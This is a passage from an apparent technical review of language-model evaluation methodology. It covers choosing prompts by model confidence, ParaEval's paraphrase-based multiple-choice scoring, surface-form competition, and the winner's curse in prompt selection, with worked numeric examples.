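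Chen, Ju and Qi (2026), in *How Confident Is the First Token?*, make the same diagnosis for text classification. They argue that low entropy on a common label and low entropy on a rare one don't show the same mastery. Their uncertainty score is essentially the logarithm of

H × (1 − prior)²

where the prior is how common the predicted label is. Suppose two predictions both have an entropy of 0.5, one for a label with a prior of 0.6 and one for a label with a prior of 0.1. The product is 0.08 for the common label and about 0.41 for the rare one, so the common label counts as *more* certain. This suits their purpose, which is to decide when a model needs extra documents, since rare labels are riskier. As a way to choose between wordings, it would make the bias towards common answers worse.

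### Which tokens count as answers

The top token may be "the", a line break or the first word of a polite introduction instead of an answer. Such tokens often have a high probability because grammar or formatting makes them predictable. Comparing only possible answers, as in the DirectX example, avoids this problem, but there are two ways to do it, and they can select different wordings.

Karmakar and Chatterjee give both definitions for multiple-choice questions. Let L be the set of valid answer letters and ℓ\* the letter that the model chooses:

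raw confidence = p(ℓ\*)

normalised confidence = p(ℓ\*) / Σ p(ℓ), summed over all ℓ in L

In an invented example, a question has four options and two wordings. Under wording 1, "A" has a probability of 0.50 and the other three letters have 0.40 between them. Under wording 2, the model tends to start a sentence instead of giving a letter, so "The" has 0.80, "B" has 0.12 and the other three letters have 0.04 between them.

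| Version of the rule | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary | A, 0.50 | The, 0.80 | The |
| Options only, raw | A, 0.50 | B, 0.12 | A |
| Options only, normalised | A, 0.56 | B, 0.75 | B |

The raw version penalises a wording for encouraging full sentences, even if the model would go on to answer correctly. The normalised version ignores this but can base its choice on very little probability, here the total of 0.16 that wording 2 gives the four letters. Neither is clearly right, so an evaluator has to report which one they used.

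The two definitions of confidence often give very different results. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed the calibration error of five small models under both. They grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Over 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, switching definitions changed the error by 0.149 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest change was for Mistral 7B on a test of sentiment in film reviews, where the same prompt gave an error of 0.891 with raw confidence and 0.066 with normalised confidence. They recommend normalised confidence for comparisons between papers.

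Most factual questions don't come with options. An evaluator can make a list from all the known answers to a relation, such as every language in the dataset. For places of death, such a list would rule out "infancy" but still allow Paris and Rome. Instead of using a list, Gabriel and Wang skip spaces, punctuation and openings like "Answer:" and measure confidence at the first token with real content.

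### Chat and reasoning models

With chat models, the most probable answer letter may differ from the answer the model then writes. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two for six chat models that are now old. On MMLU, the two answers differed on 51% of questions for Llama 2 7B and on 9% to 35% for the other models. Llama 2 7B scored 34.9% when graded by its first token and 41.0% when graded by its written answers. The mismatches came partly from responses that opened with words like "Sure" and partly from refusals.

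A formatting example can also change the first token. When Wang and colleagues added a sample question whose answer was "C" to a set of opinion questions, Llama 2 70B's most probable letter was "C" about 85% of the time. When the prompt had no sample and told the model to start with a single letter, the figure was 32%. An evaluator who included the sample in one prompt variant could easily mistake this copying for confidence.

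Models that reason before they answer pose a more basic problem. Their first token begins the reasoning, so its probability is little evidence about the answer. The final answer's probability is not much better, since the model has usually already stated the answer in its reasoning and only has to repeat it. A flawed argument can make the last token as probable as a sound argument can. As Karmakar and Chatterjee point out, neither of their definitions measures the probability of the answer a model gives after reasoning.

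Averaging over the whole response doesn't clearly solve this. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared a maths model's entropy on each problem with the share of its 64 responses that were correct. The rank correlation, averaged over three sets of problems, was close to zero (0.07). This comparison is also between different problems, so entropy could still help to choose between wordings of the same problem.

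Asking the model how confident it is did worse than using token probability in both studies that tried it. In Gabriel and Wang's comparison, stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 70% of the time, against 82% for the first token's probability. On a hard test with ten options per question, stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy for the five models Karmakar and Chatterjee tested.

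### Minimum entropy and mutual information

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest test of ways to choose prompts from a model's probabilities alone, comparing them on 13 datasets. The results are now mostly of historical interest because the ten models tested, with 1.3 to 66 billion parameters, were from the GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM era.

The closest relative of the top-token rule in their comparison is the minimum-entropy method described earlier, which they call MDL, for "minimum description length":

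t_MDL = argmin H(Y | x, t), taken over all t in T

Mutual information chooses one prompt for a whole dataset X instead. It keeps the prompt with the largest value of

H( (1/|X|) Σ p(y | x, t) ) − (1/|X|) Σ H(Y | x, t), with both sums over all x in X

The first term is the entropy of the model's average answer distribution, which is high if different questions get different answers. The second is the average entropy for individual questions, which is low if the model is confident. The method therefore favours prompts whose answers are confident and vary from question to question.

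Suppose half the people in a dataset speak French and half English. One prompt gives the right language a probability of 0.9 for everyone. Another gives "French" 0.9 for everyone, regardless of what they speak. Both have an entropy of 0.47 bits on every question, so the minimum-entropy method ranks them equally. The average distribution is 50–50 for the first prompt, with an entropy of 1 bit, so its mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. For the second prompt, the average distribution is the same as the distribution for each person, so the mutual information is 0.47 − 0.47 = 0. It would still be 0 if the second prompt gave "French" 0.99, although the minimum-entropy method would then choose that prompt over the first.

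Mutual information doesn't measure accuracy. A prompt that made the model answer "English" for every French speaker and "French" for every English speaker would also get 0.53 bits. A good prompt can also score low if nearly everyone has the same correct answer. If 95% of people speak French, a prompt that makes the model answer correctly for everyone with complete confidence has only 0.29 bits. A prompt that makes it confidently give one answer for the half of people with shorter names and another for the rest has 1 bit.

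Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*. They tried 20 templates on each of eight datasets. With the largest GPT-3 model, the template with the highest mutual information beat the average template on all eight datasets and was the best of the 20 on three. On average, it closed 90% of the gap between the average template and the best one. The researchers expected confidence to be useful partly because they thought GPT-3 was well calibrated, which they inferred from how few times it had been trained on the same data.

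In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the best method depended on the type of dataset:

| Type of dataset | Methods that did best |
|---|---|
| Balanced (each label about equally common) | Minimum entropy and most varied answers, with mutual information close behind |
| Unbalanced | Mutual information |
| Dynamic (the options differ for every question) | Minimum entropy, most varied answers and agreement with the other prompts |

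Choosing the prompt with the "most varied answers" means choosing the one whose top answers are spread most evenly over the labels. This works best if the true answers are evenly spread too. Mutual information did badly on the dynamic datasets partly because Sorensen and colleagues' version uses only the first token of each option, and the options in these datasets were whole sentences.

LE ("local entropy") selects prompts with *high* average entropy, so its poor results don't count against choosing by confidence. But the choice of datasets probably made choosing by confidence look better than it is. Yang and colleagues excluded datasets on which every prompt did worse than chance, and a model that can't do a task is especially likely to be confident for bad reasons. They also excluded datasets so unbalanced that always giving the most common label would do well, because a method that had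 collapsed onto one label might look good on them by accident. Excluding these was sensible for comparing methods, but many factual relations are just as unbalanced, including LAMA's continent relation.

A further experiment suggests that answer priors were a large part of the problem. Yang and colleagues divided each answer's probability by its average over the whole dataset, so that a label the prompt always favours loses its advantage, and then rescaled the results. After this correction removed much of the answer prior, choosing the most confident prompt, the one with the lowest average entropy, worked about as well as a version of mutual information, which is designed to penalise that prior. These were the two best methods, and the prompts chosen by mutual information achieved 97% of the score of the best single prompt.

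### Agreement between sampled answers

Gerych, Rizk and colleagues (2024), in *Who Knows the Answer?*, chose a prompt for each question using a measure of confidence that doesn't rely on token probabilities. They sampled several answers under each template and measured how similar the answers were in wording. This also works for long answers and for models whose developers don't reveal probabilities, but it requires running the model many more times.

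Their templates all worded the question the same way but contained different sets of three solved examples. The datasets were StrategyQA (questions that need some reasoning), TriviaQA, and a simple task of turning statements into questions. The table gives the accuracy of the average template, then the accuracy from keeping the most confident template for each question.

| Model | StrategyQA | TriviaQA | Forming questions |
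|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | 48.7 → 50.9 | 21.1 → 25.3 | 61.5 → 70.2 |
| FLAN-UL2 | 68.5 → 70.1 | 42.2 → 45.9 | 69.4 → 87.7 |
| MPT-30B | 24.4 → 33.6 | 28.0 → 45.1 | 24.5 → 62.0 |
| BLOOM | 25.2 → 31.6 | 43.0 → 45.8 | 98.5 → 97.2 |
| All four models | 41.7 → 61.6 | 33.6 → 54.2 | 65.9 → 94.8 |

With a single model, choosing by confidence beat the average template in 11 of 12 cases. It also beat the one template with the highest average confidence in 11 of 12, so choosing separately for each question helped somewhat. These are the best results for confidence in any of these studies, and the TriviaQA results concern factual knowledge. However, the scoring was lenient, since an answer to a trivia or reasoning question counted as right if its overlap score with the reference answer exceeded 0.3 out of 1.

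In the last row, the choice was between models as well as templates. Choosing by confidence still scored well above the average, but on StrategyQA it scored 61.6%, while FLAN-UL2 alone scored 70.1%. One of the weaker models must often have been more consistent than FLAN-UL2 while being wrong. Confidence levels may not be comparable between models, or between prompts that differ a great deal.

Gerych and colleagues' own method avoids running every template by using similar questions to predict the model's confidence with each one. On StrategyQA with all four models, choosing by predicted confidence worked better than choosing by measured confidence (69.0% against 61.6%). Gerych and colleagues suggest that the predictions smooth out cases where a model is unusually confident for no good reason.

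### Confident failures

Choosing prompts for low entropy can fail badly if the same process also creates the prompts. In *DynaPrompt*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied this in CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with short texts. They adjusted the numbers that represent the prompt to reduce the entropy of CLIP's predictions, without using correct labels.

When the prompt was reset after each image, accuracy on a set of difficult photographs was 54.8%, compared with 47.9% for CLIP without tuning. When the adjusted prompt was carried over to the next image, accuracy over the whole set fell to 7.0%. Each wrong but confident prediction moved the prompt further in the wrong direction, until the model gave wrong answers with very low entropy. A version that updated the prompt only after correct predictions, which requires the labels, reached 59.4%.

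To solve this, they kept several prompts and required each one not only to have low entropy but also to become less confident when they cropped and resized the image. If confidence hardly changes with the image, it probably doesn't come from the image, just as confidence that remains after removing the subject doesn't come from the subject. With both checks, accuracy on the difficult photographs was 56.2%. A fixed list of paraphrases can't drift this way, but it can produce the same kind of error if it contains a prompt with a strong prior.

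Misleading context is another source of confident mistakes. In *LODESTAR*, Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each of about 5,000 questions and had Llama 3.1 8B answer each question once with each passage. Keeping the lowest-entropy answer to each question gave an average F1 score (here, the overlap with the correct answer) of 0.515, up from 0.477 when using the passage that the search system ranked first. But 59.6% of the kept answers did not exactly match a correct answer.

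Hsu and colleagues had two other language models identify passages that were on topic but would lead to a wrong answer. These made up 28.9% of all passages and 30.3% of those the entropy rule chose, so the rule was slightly worse than chance at avoiding them. Because a passage that clearly states the wrong answer makes a model as confident as one that states the right answer, the rule's gain in F1 probably came from avoiding passages that contained no answer and left the model uncertain.

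They then trained a short piece of text, placed between the passage and the question, to raise the entropy more on misleading passages than on helpful ones. This lowered the share of misleading passages to 26.0% and raised F1 to 0.534.

This result is relevant when an evaluator's prompt variants add context to the question. For example, "The Intel-compatible software DirectX is developed by ___" tests the same fact as the plain version, but it could easily make BERT more confident in "Intel". The result is not direct evidence about paraphrases, because the ten prompts contained different information.

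### The effects on accuracy and on stated confidence

The usual justification for the top-token rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated. *CogGuide* (2025), which uses the rule to choose between reasoning strategies, justifies it as the choice with the lowest expected error. That follows if each probability is the true chance that the answer is right, given everything the evaluator can see. But a model can be calibrated under each wording separately without meeting this condition, because the evaluator can also see how confident the model is under the other wordings.

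Suppose there are two variants, and each gives its top answer a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.5 the other half, independently of the other variant. Answers at 0.9 are right 96% of the time when the other variant's confidence is also 0.9, and 84% of the time when it is 0.5. These cases are equally common, so each variant's answers at 0.9 are right 90% of the time overall. Answers at 0.5 are right half the time, whatever the other variant's confidence, so both variants are perfectly calibrated.

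| Confidence under the two variants | Share of questions | Confidence after selection | Right after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 25% | 0.9 | 96% |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 50% | 0.9 | 84% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 25% | 0.5 | 50% |

After selection, the mixed case is twice as common as the case with two confident variants. Answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 are therefore right (96 + 2 × 84) / 3 = 88% of the time. The rule makes a calibrated model slightly overconfident because it discards the second variant's lower confidence.

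The rule is still well worth using in this example, because it raises accuracy from 70% for the average variant to 78.5%. Average confidence rises slightly more, from 0.70 to 0.80.

Using more wordings can make the overconfidence much worse. Suppose a model has not stored a fact, and each wording has an independent 10% chance of producing a confident answer anyway. With one wording, the evaluator gets a confident answer to 10% of such questions. With ten wordings, the share rises to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

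The stated confidence can never fall below the average across the prompt variants, since the rule keeps the highest probability. It will probably exceed the accuracy too, but this is not mathematically certain. If the 96% and 84% in the example were swapped, answers at 0.9 would be right 92% of the time after selection. That would require a model to be less reliable when it is confident under both wordings, which could happen with a widespread misconception but would be unusual. An evaluator who wants to report the confidence should check it against accuracy *after* selection, on facts with known answers.

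Choosing the most confident prompt can raise or lower accuracy. Accuracy rose in most of Gerych and colleagues' tests, but a single wording with a strong prior can reduce it to zero. Because the rule never uses the correct answers, its accuracy is a fair measure of how well someone would do by asking every variant and keeping the most confident reply. As an estimate of what the model has stored, it can be too low, because it misses facts that the model gives correctly only under less confident wordings, as with DirectX. It can also be too high, because it counts guesses as knowledge when the answer a prompt is biased towards happens to be common in the dataset, as "French" is among native languages.

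## What happens when wrong answers get the same search

The correct-answer rule searches for the wording that most favours the correct answer. One check is to run the same search for every wrong answer and see whether the correct one still wins. For question wordings, the top-token rule already does this, and on DirectX the correct answer loses. Because the top-token rule includes wrong answers in the search, its score can never be higher than the correct-answer rule's when a wording is selected separately for each fact.

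ParaEval, a 2026 method for scoring multiple-choice tests, provides the closest controlled comparison of the two kinds of search. It tests the same models with the search applied to the right answer alone, to the wrong answers alone and to all the answers. ParaEval rewords the answers rather than the question, so its results do not transfer directly to prompt variants.

### Surface-form competition

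ParaEval addresses a problem that Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named and described in *Surface Form Competition*. A model divides its probability among all possible strings, including different ways of saying the same thing. In one of their examples, the task is to choose what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model is likely to give much more probability to "Bathtub", which isn't on the list. "Whirlpool bath" can then lose to "Puddle" even if the model strongly favours baths. Similarly, GPT-3 chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but "Canada" over "U.S. of A."

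Their remedy is to divide the probability of each answer y by its probability without the question:

score(y) = p(y | question) / p(y | generic lead-in)

The lead-in is a short text such as "the answer is:". A rare phrase has a low probability both after the question and after the lead-in, so dividing the first probability by the second largely cancels out its rarity. The result is a form of pointwise mutual information, or PMI. With the largest GPT-3 model, this score raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on ARC-Easy, another set of school science questions, from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that many right answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases, which are probable even without the question, so the division lowers their scores.

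To test whether competition explained why plain probability did worse than PMI, they reversed a set of questions about causes and effects. For example, they compared how probable each of two causes made the statement that the bar closed, rather than how probable each cause was after "The bar closed because". Both causes are then scored on the same string, so different wordings no longer compete. They concluded that competition was the main reason, but the evidence is thin. Across four sizes of GPT-3, reversing the questions left the accuracy of plain probability at 68.4% for one model and changed it from 75.8% to 76.8%, 79.2% to 79.0%, and 85.2% to 83.6% for the others.

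### How ParaEval scores an option

ParaEval has a language model write several paraphrases of every option. Let x be the question, a an option and V(a) the set of its wordings, including the original. Then

score(a) = max log p(v | x), taken over all v in V(a)

answer = argmax score(a), taken over all options a

The log probability of a wording is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. The method picks the option with the most probable wording. This is the top-token rule applied to whole answers instead of tokens. Both methods compare all the probabilities together and keep the largest, without using the answer key.

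An ARC-Easy question about ecological relationships, whose right answer is "parasite-host", shows the method at its best. The results are converted here from log probabilities.

| Option | Probability of the original wording | Probability of the best wording |
|---|---|---|
| mutualism | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| parasite-host | 0.015 | 0.61 (as "parasitism") |
| commensalism | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| predator-prey | 0.006 | 0.006 |

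Standard scoring takes "mutualism" as the model's answer and marks it wrong. But the model assigns more than half of its probability to "parasitism", so no wording of a wrong answer could have received a higher probability. It is hard to argue that the model lacked the answer.

### Models trained on the same text in different words

ParaEval tests how much wording matters in general by training models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (1B, 3B and 8B) on English web text, and others on a Spanish translation of the same text. Another 1B model was trained on the English text after it had been translated into Spanish and back. All these models were trained on the same facts, so a difference in their scores should come from wording. Each language had its own tokenizer, because a tokenizer that splits Spanish words into more pieces gives Spanish answers lower total probabilities.

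These controls removed most of the original gap. With ordinary web text and a standard tokenizer, the Spanish 1B model trailed the English one by 14.3 points on ARC-Easy. A Spanish tokenizer reduced the gap to 11.8 points, and translated training text reduced it to 5.9. With five solved examples, prompts in Spanish and no correction for answer length, the gap was 2.3 points, which was all that remained for paraphrasing the answers to explain.

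| Benchmark | Model size | English lead, standard scoring | English lead, ParaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 1B | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3B | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8B | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| HellaSwag | 8B | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 1B | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 8B | 3.4 | 0.4 |

(ARC-Challenge contains harder science questions than ARC-Easy. HellaSwag asks which ending best continues a short passage.)

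The back-translated model is the cleaner control because it was tested in the same language. Its deficit shrank from 2.3 points to 0.1 on ARC-Easy, and on HellaSwag it went from 4.4 points behind to 1.3 points ahead.

The published answer sets contain about five to six times as much text as the originals, which suggests roughly five or six wordings per option. In a separate experiment, the developers pooled paraphrases by Claude, GPT and Gemini models and drew different numbers of them at random. Using more wordings reduced the ARC-Easy difference from 2.3 points with the original wording alone to 0.5 points with 13 wordings.

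A smaller difference is evidence for ParaEval only if the models know the same things. This is plausible, since three language models rated 500 of the translated documents 4.5 out of 5 on average for preserving meaning. But the result is less robust than it appears in the table. With a correction for answer length, ParaEval reduced the ARC-Easy difference only from 4.3 to 2.5 points. On HellaSwag, Claude's paraphrases removed the 1B difference, but Gemini's left it at 0.8 points.

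ParaEval also lowered HellaSwag scores by about three points at every size, from 54.6% to 51.6% for the English 8B model. ParaEval attributes the drop to standard scoring having helped the models by wording some wrong options badly. Holtzman and colleagues' account of HellaSwag suggests another explanation. An older language model wrote the test's wrong endings, which are often on topic but strange in themselves, and the test largely measures whether a model can detect that strangeness. A modern model's paraphrase may remove some of the strangeness that shows an ending is wrong.

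### Searching for one side only

The developers also tried paraphrasing only the correct option and leaving the wrong options unchanged. The table compares this with standard scoring and with ParaEval, using the English models and Claude's paraphrases.

| Benchmark and model | Standard | Correct option only | All options |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, 1B | 72.3% | 79.9% | 70.5% |
| ARC-Challenge, 3B | 46.9% | 61.3% | 48.3% |
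| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 54.4% | 68.2% | 56.7% |
| MMLU, 1B | 33.3% | 62.5% | 34.0% |
| MMLU, 8B | 41.2% | 69.6% | 42.1% |

On the two ARC tests, the one-sided search added about 8 points at 1B and 14 at 3B and 8B. Giving paraphrases only to the wrong options lowered ARC scores by about 12 to 13 points. (The developers' introduction puts the gain from the first condition at 5 to 8 points, which fits ARC-Easy but not ARC-Challenge. For four much larger models, their text gives 5 to 9 points, but the results in their appendix range from 3.4 to 21.6.)

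The definitions explain the direction of these changes but not their size. Extra wordings can raise an option's score but never lower it, so paraphrasing the correct option cannot lower measured knowledge, and paraphrasing the wrong ones cannot raise it.

ParaEval interprets changes from wrong to right answers as knowledge that unnatural wording had hidden. It also warns that paraphrasing only the correct option gives an optimistic score. Both effects could contribute to the same 8 to 14 points, and the paper's results give some idea of how much each contributes.

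Start with a model that knows nothing and has no preference among the wordings. If the correct option has n wordings and three wrong options have one each, the most probable of the n + 3 wordings belongs to the correct option with probability

n / (n + 3)

If only the correct option has six wordings, a model with no knowledge would score 6/9, or 67%. If all four options have six, it would score 6/24, or 25%, the same as guessing. If only the wrong options have six, it would score 1/19, or about 5%. The effect should be smaller with real paraphrases, because paraphrases of one option share words and meaning, so their probabilities rise and fall together.

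The MMLU results are similar. The 1B model is not far above chance under standard scoring. The one-sided search nearly doubles its score, while the even-handed search adds less than a point. The one-sided search also ranks the models implausibly. The 8B model scores 69.6%, ahead of Llama 3.1 70B (66.0%), Qwen2.5 72B (66.1%), Nemotron 3 120B (66.9%) and GPT-OSS 120B (61.4%). Under ParaEval, those four score between 50.0% and 59.7%, and the 8B model scores 42.1%. If the one-sided score measured hidden knowledge, a small model trained briefly on web text would contain more knowledge than four models at least eight times its size.

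The search also raises the probability of wrong options about as much as that of right ones. For the English 1B model on ARC-Easy, the best paraphrase raised the log probability of right options by 1.50 on average and that of wrong options by 1.79. This made right options about 4.5 times as probable and wrong ones about 6 times as probable.

ARC-Easy provides the strongest evidence for hidden knowledge. ParaEval changed 102 of the English 1B model's answers from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong. The net loss of 47 answers lowered the score by 1.9 points, so the 102 corrections amount to about 4 points. All of them must also appear in the one-sided gain of 7.6 points, because a correct option that outscores the best wordings of the wrong options also outscores their original wordings. So a little over half of the one-sided gain remains when the wrong answers get the same search.

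Not all of the surviving half is hidden knowledge. Two people checked 20 of the English paraphrases and judged that 19 had kept their meaning, but a paraphrase can keep the meaning and still add a clue. In a question about identifying minerals, the right option lost under standard scoring as "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile" but won when reworded as "Streak test". The paraphrasing model supplied the link between the procedure and its name, so the tested model may only associate the term with minerals, without knowing what the test involves.

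Failing the even-handed search also doesn't prove that the model lacks the answer. In another question, the right option, "the direction of the motion", had a log probability of −7.2. It beat the wrong option "the amount of distance traveled during motion" (−20.8) but lost to its paraphrase "distance traveled" (−4.4), a very common phrase. The even-handed search finds each option's most familiar wording, but a phrase's familiarity is not evidence that it answers the question.

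### Taking the maximum, the sum or the average

ParaEval keeps only one wording per option, so it doesn't solve the original form of surface-form competition. In an example from *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025), the question is "Who barks?", the options are "dog" and "cat", and the model gives "dog" 0.3, "puppy" 0.3 and "cat" 0.4. If "puppy" counts as a wording of "dog", the maximum for that option is still 0.3, so "cat" wins. "Dog" would win if the two probabilities were added, for a total of 0.6.

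ParaEval compares the maximum with this sum and with the average of the log probabilities. Each cell gives the English model's score, then the Spanish model's.

| Method | ARC-Easy, 1B | ARC-Challenge, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 70.5% / 70.2% | 56.7% / 56.2% |
| Sum | 71.2% / 70.6% | 57.3% / 56.2% |
| Average | 67.2% / 62.4% | 52.3% / 48.2% |

The average does badly because one awkward paraphrase can lower an option's score, however probable its most natural wording is. The developers chose the maximum because it usually left the smallest difference between languages. On ARC-Easy, that difference was 0.3 points with the maximum and 0.6 with the sum, but the maximum's advantage is smaller than the variation between training runs. The sum also comes closer to measuring how much probability the model gives to an idea in any wording, which is what an evaluator wants to know.

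### Showing the model its options

Another way to reduce competition is to list the options in the prompt, so that the model has a reason to use their exact words. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition could matter at all. Let M be the total probability of the listed options, p₁ that of the most probable one and p₂ that of the runner-up. Competition cannot have changed the model's choice if

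1 − M < p₁ − p₂

If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 remains for all other strings. Even if all of them meant "puddle", its total would be 0.45, so "whirlpool bath" would still be more probable.

They tested six models from that period on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Listing the options with letters and adding one solved example moved nearly all the probability onto the options. With two examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of the answers from models trained to follow instructions.

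Accuracy did not always rise with the probability on the options. On MMLU, FLAN-T5 and the strongest GPT-3 model were more accurate with prompts that put more probability on the options, with rank correlations of 1.00 and 0.98. For a smaller GPT-3 model and OPT 30B, the correlation was −0.84, so the prompts that put the most probability on the options tended to give the lowest accuracy. Listing the options shows a model which strings are allowed, but not which one is right. In tests without any question, listing the options raised the average probability on them from 0% to 67%, while accuracy stayed near chance.

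PMI helped in Wiegreffe and colleagues' tests when the prompt didn't list the options, and usually hurt the strongest models. Qian and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026. When they compared PMI with other corrections by how clearly scores stood out from chance, PMI came out ahead in 66% of the comparisons for their small models and 17% for three larger ones. Letter answers were more useful in larger models, though scoring the full answer text still worked better overall. ParaEval has no answer text to paraphrase when the model outputs only a letter. This limits its use with current chatbots, which are usually given the options and pick one.

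### From answer wordings to question wordings

The general lesson about one-sided search carries over to prompt variants, but the figure of 8 to 14 points does not. Rewording "Microsoft" leaves the probability of "Intel" unchanged, whereas rewording the question changes both probabilities. The correct-answer rule may therefore gain less than ParaEval's one-sided condition, because a wording that favours "Microsoft" may favour "Intel" even more. It may also gain more, because rewording the question can lower a wrong answer's probability, as "released" did with "Intel".

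Even when wrong answers get the same search as correct ones, a common phrase such as "distance traveled" can skew ParaEval's results, and a strong answer prior can skew the top-token rule's choice of prompts. The prior is probably the bigger problem, because it can affect every subject in a relation and because many answers in factual tests are names of one or two words, which leave little to paraphrase.

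Two experiments described earlier gave wrong answers nearly the same prompt search as right ones. Bhargava and colleagues allowed the prompt to be any text, and they could make plausible wrong tokens come first almost as often as the right one. They also made some of the least likely tokens come first by adding four tokens or fewer. Yin and colleagues allowed only paraphrases, and their search elicited far fewer false answers than true ones, though the false answers may have been less common to begin with.

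A better test would take plausible wrong answers of the same type, such as other software companies for DirectX, and search the same set of paraphrases for each. The evaluator could then count how often the search makes a wrong answer the model's first choice. Repeating the search with the subject removed would show how much of the success comes from the wordings alone. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* proposes a related control for multiple-choice tests, where a model's choice can depend more on the options than on the question. The control is a score based on how much the question shifts the probability of each option.

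## Choosing a prompt and scoring it on the same questions

An evaluator who wants one prompt for a whole benchmark often tries several and keeps the one that gets the most questions right. That prompt's score on the same questions will tend to be too high, even if the prompt gives away nothing about the answers, because the highest score is often partly due to chance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

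### Twenty equally good prompts

Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 60%, meaning that each would get 60% of an unlimited supply of similar questions right. The evaluator has 100 questions. A prompt's score on them depends partly on luck, with a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points

Scores of 55% and 65% would therefore both be unremarkable. If the 20 scores are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest is on average 1.87 standard errors, or about 9 points, above the true accuracy. The evaluator can expect to report about 69% for a prompt that will score 60% on new questions.

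*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) gives a proof that the best of N independent scores from the same distribution is too high on average. Let F(x) be the probability that one score is at most x. The probability that all N scores are at most x is F(x)^N, which is smaller than F(x) unless F(x) is 0 or 1. The best score is therefore more likely than a single score to exceed x, so its average is higher.

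The table shows the expected excess, in points, for independent scores and a true accuracy of 60%.

| Prompts tried | 100 questions | 400 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 11.0 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

Four times as many questions halve the excess. Ten times as many prompts, from 5 to 50, don't quite double it.

### Why sharing the questions helps

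In practice, evaluators test every prompt on the same 100 questions, so the scores are not independent. If the questions happen to be easy, all 20 scores rise together, which doesn't help any one prompt win. Only luck that differs between prompts adds to the winner's excess.

If two prompts each had a true accuracy of 60% and their results were independent, one would be right and the other wrong on 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the questions. Paraphrases usually differ on fewer. If each pair of prompts differs on a share d of the questions, the relevant standard error is √(d / 200) instead of 4.9 points. With d = 12%, the standard error is 2.4 points, and the expected excess falls from 9.1 to 4.6 points. If all the prompts got the same questions right, choosing between them would add no excess.

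Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured the effect of sharing questions. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in eight configurations, with and without solved examples, step-by-step reasoning and randomness in its output. They treated each configuration's score on the full benchmarks as its true accuracy, then drew thousands of small tests from the same questions. The table shows how many points the winning score on the small tests exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by.

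| Benchmark | All eight share 64 questions | Each gets its own 8 questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.1 | 18.9 |
| GSM8K | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| MATH-500 | 1.2 | 13.7 |

Sharing questions explains only part of the difference. When configurations were scored on separate questions, each also had an eighth as many, which alone makes the standard error 2.8 times as large. Viakhirev and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, positively correlated scores can have a larger excess than independent scores with the same variances. Sharing questions is still clearly the better design in these tests, though it takes eight times as many model runs.

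### When some prompts really are better

Real prompts are rarely all equally good. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of s, and the luck that differs between them has a standard error of e. If both follow normal distributions, the share of the winner's lead over the average prompt that is real is, on average,

s² / (s² + e²)

With s = 3 points and e = 4 points, the observed scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of 20 prompts scores about 9.3 points above the average. Of that lead, 3.4 points (36%) reflect better accuracy and the other 6 are luck. It therefore makes sense to keep the top prompt, but its score is a poor estimate of its accuracy.

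Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use this model to study systems that rewrite their own prompts. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of an instruction, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. Hu and Tang also scored the final instructions on 600 held-out questions. When the fixed set had 16 questions, the final score on that set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, depending on the task and model. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points.

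On Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' messages by topic, the loops with 16 questions gained 12.5 points on those questions and essentially nothing on the held-out ones. This is compatible with the finding by Melcer and colleagues that repeated tuning on 30 questions did not lower test accuracy, because a prompt's score on the questions used to select it can become far too high without the prompt getting worse.

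Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, a program that improves prompts by having a language model examine their errors. When GEPA started from an already strong prompt and chose prompts by their scores on 16 validation questions, those scores rose by 25 points on both Banking77 and TREC, a question-classification test. On held-out questions, the gains were 4.1 points for Banking77 and 1.6 for TREC.

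### Held-out questions

The standard remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on a held-out set. Luck on the held-out questions did not affect which prompt was chosen, so it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

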